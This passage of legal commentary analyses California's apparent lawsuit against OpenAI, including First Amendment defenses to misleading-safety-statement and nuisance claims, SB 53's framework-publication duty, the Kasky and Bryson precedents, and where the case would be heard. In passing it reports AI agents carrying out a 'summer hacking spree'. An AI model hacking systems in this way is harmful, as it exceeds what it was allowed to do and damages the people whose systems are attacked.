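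*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. The company allegedly responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company can object to a subpoena as compelled speech, but courts routinely enforce demands for evidence about a specific suspected violation. Such a demand is a weaker basis for a First Amendment challenge than a standing duty to publish opinions about risk.

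OpenAI has a somewhat better First Amendment argument against the claim that it misled the public. It could argue that its safety posts were contributions to public debate rather than commercial speech. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), where Nike had used press releases and letters to defend working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated those statements as commercial speech because Nike was describing its own business to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed it without resolving the question. The nuisance claim is harder to answer with the First Amendment because it concerns how OpenAI ran its tests.

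If California added a claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by publishing a misleading framework, OpenAI could respond that the state had no right to make it publish one. OpenAI would not need to prove standing, since the state would already be seeking a penalty from it. But a state judge would hear the argument first, because a federal defense is not normally enough to move a case to federal court. Federal judges also usually refuse to hear a company's separate challenge to a law while the state is enforcing that law against it in state court. A developer that wants a federal judge to decide should therefore sue before the state does.

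The defense might not work even if the duty to publish were unconstitutional. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), a union officer convicted of filing a false affidavit argued that the government had no right to demand the affidavit. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, explaining that the legal system offers ways to challenge the government's questions and "lying is not one of them". By the same reasoning, a developer that objects to SB 53 could refuse to publish a framework and contest the penalty, but it could not safely publish a false framework.

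The Justice Department could file a brief supporting OpenAI in the San Francisco court, but it could not intervene there as it did in Colorado, because section 2000h-2 covers only federal cases. Defeating SB 53 would not end the lawsuit if the state can prove its claims under the older laws. Those laws apply to every kind of business, so the Task Force would struggle to argue that they are state AI laws.
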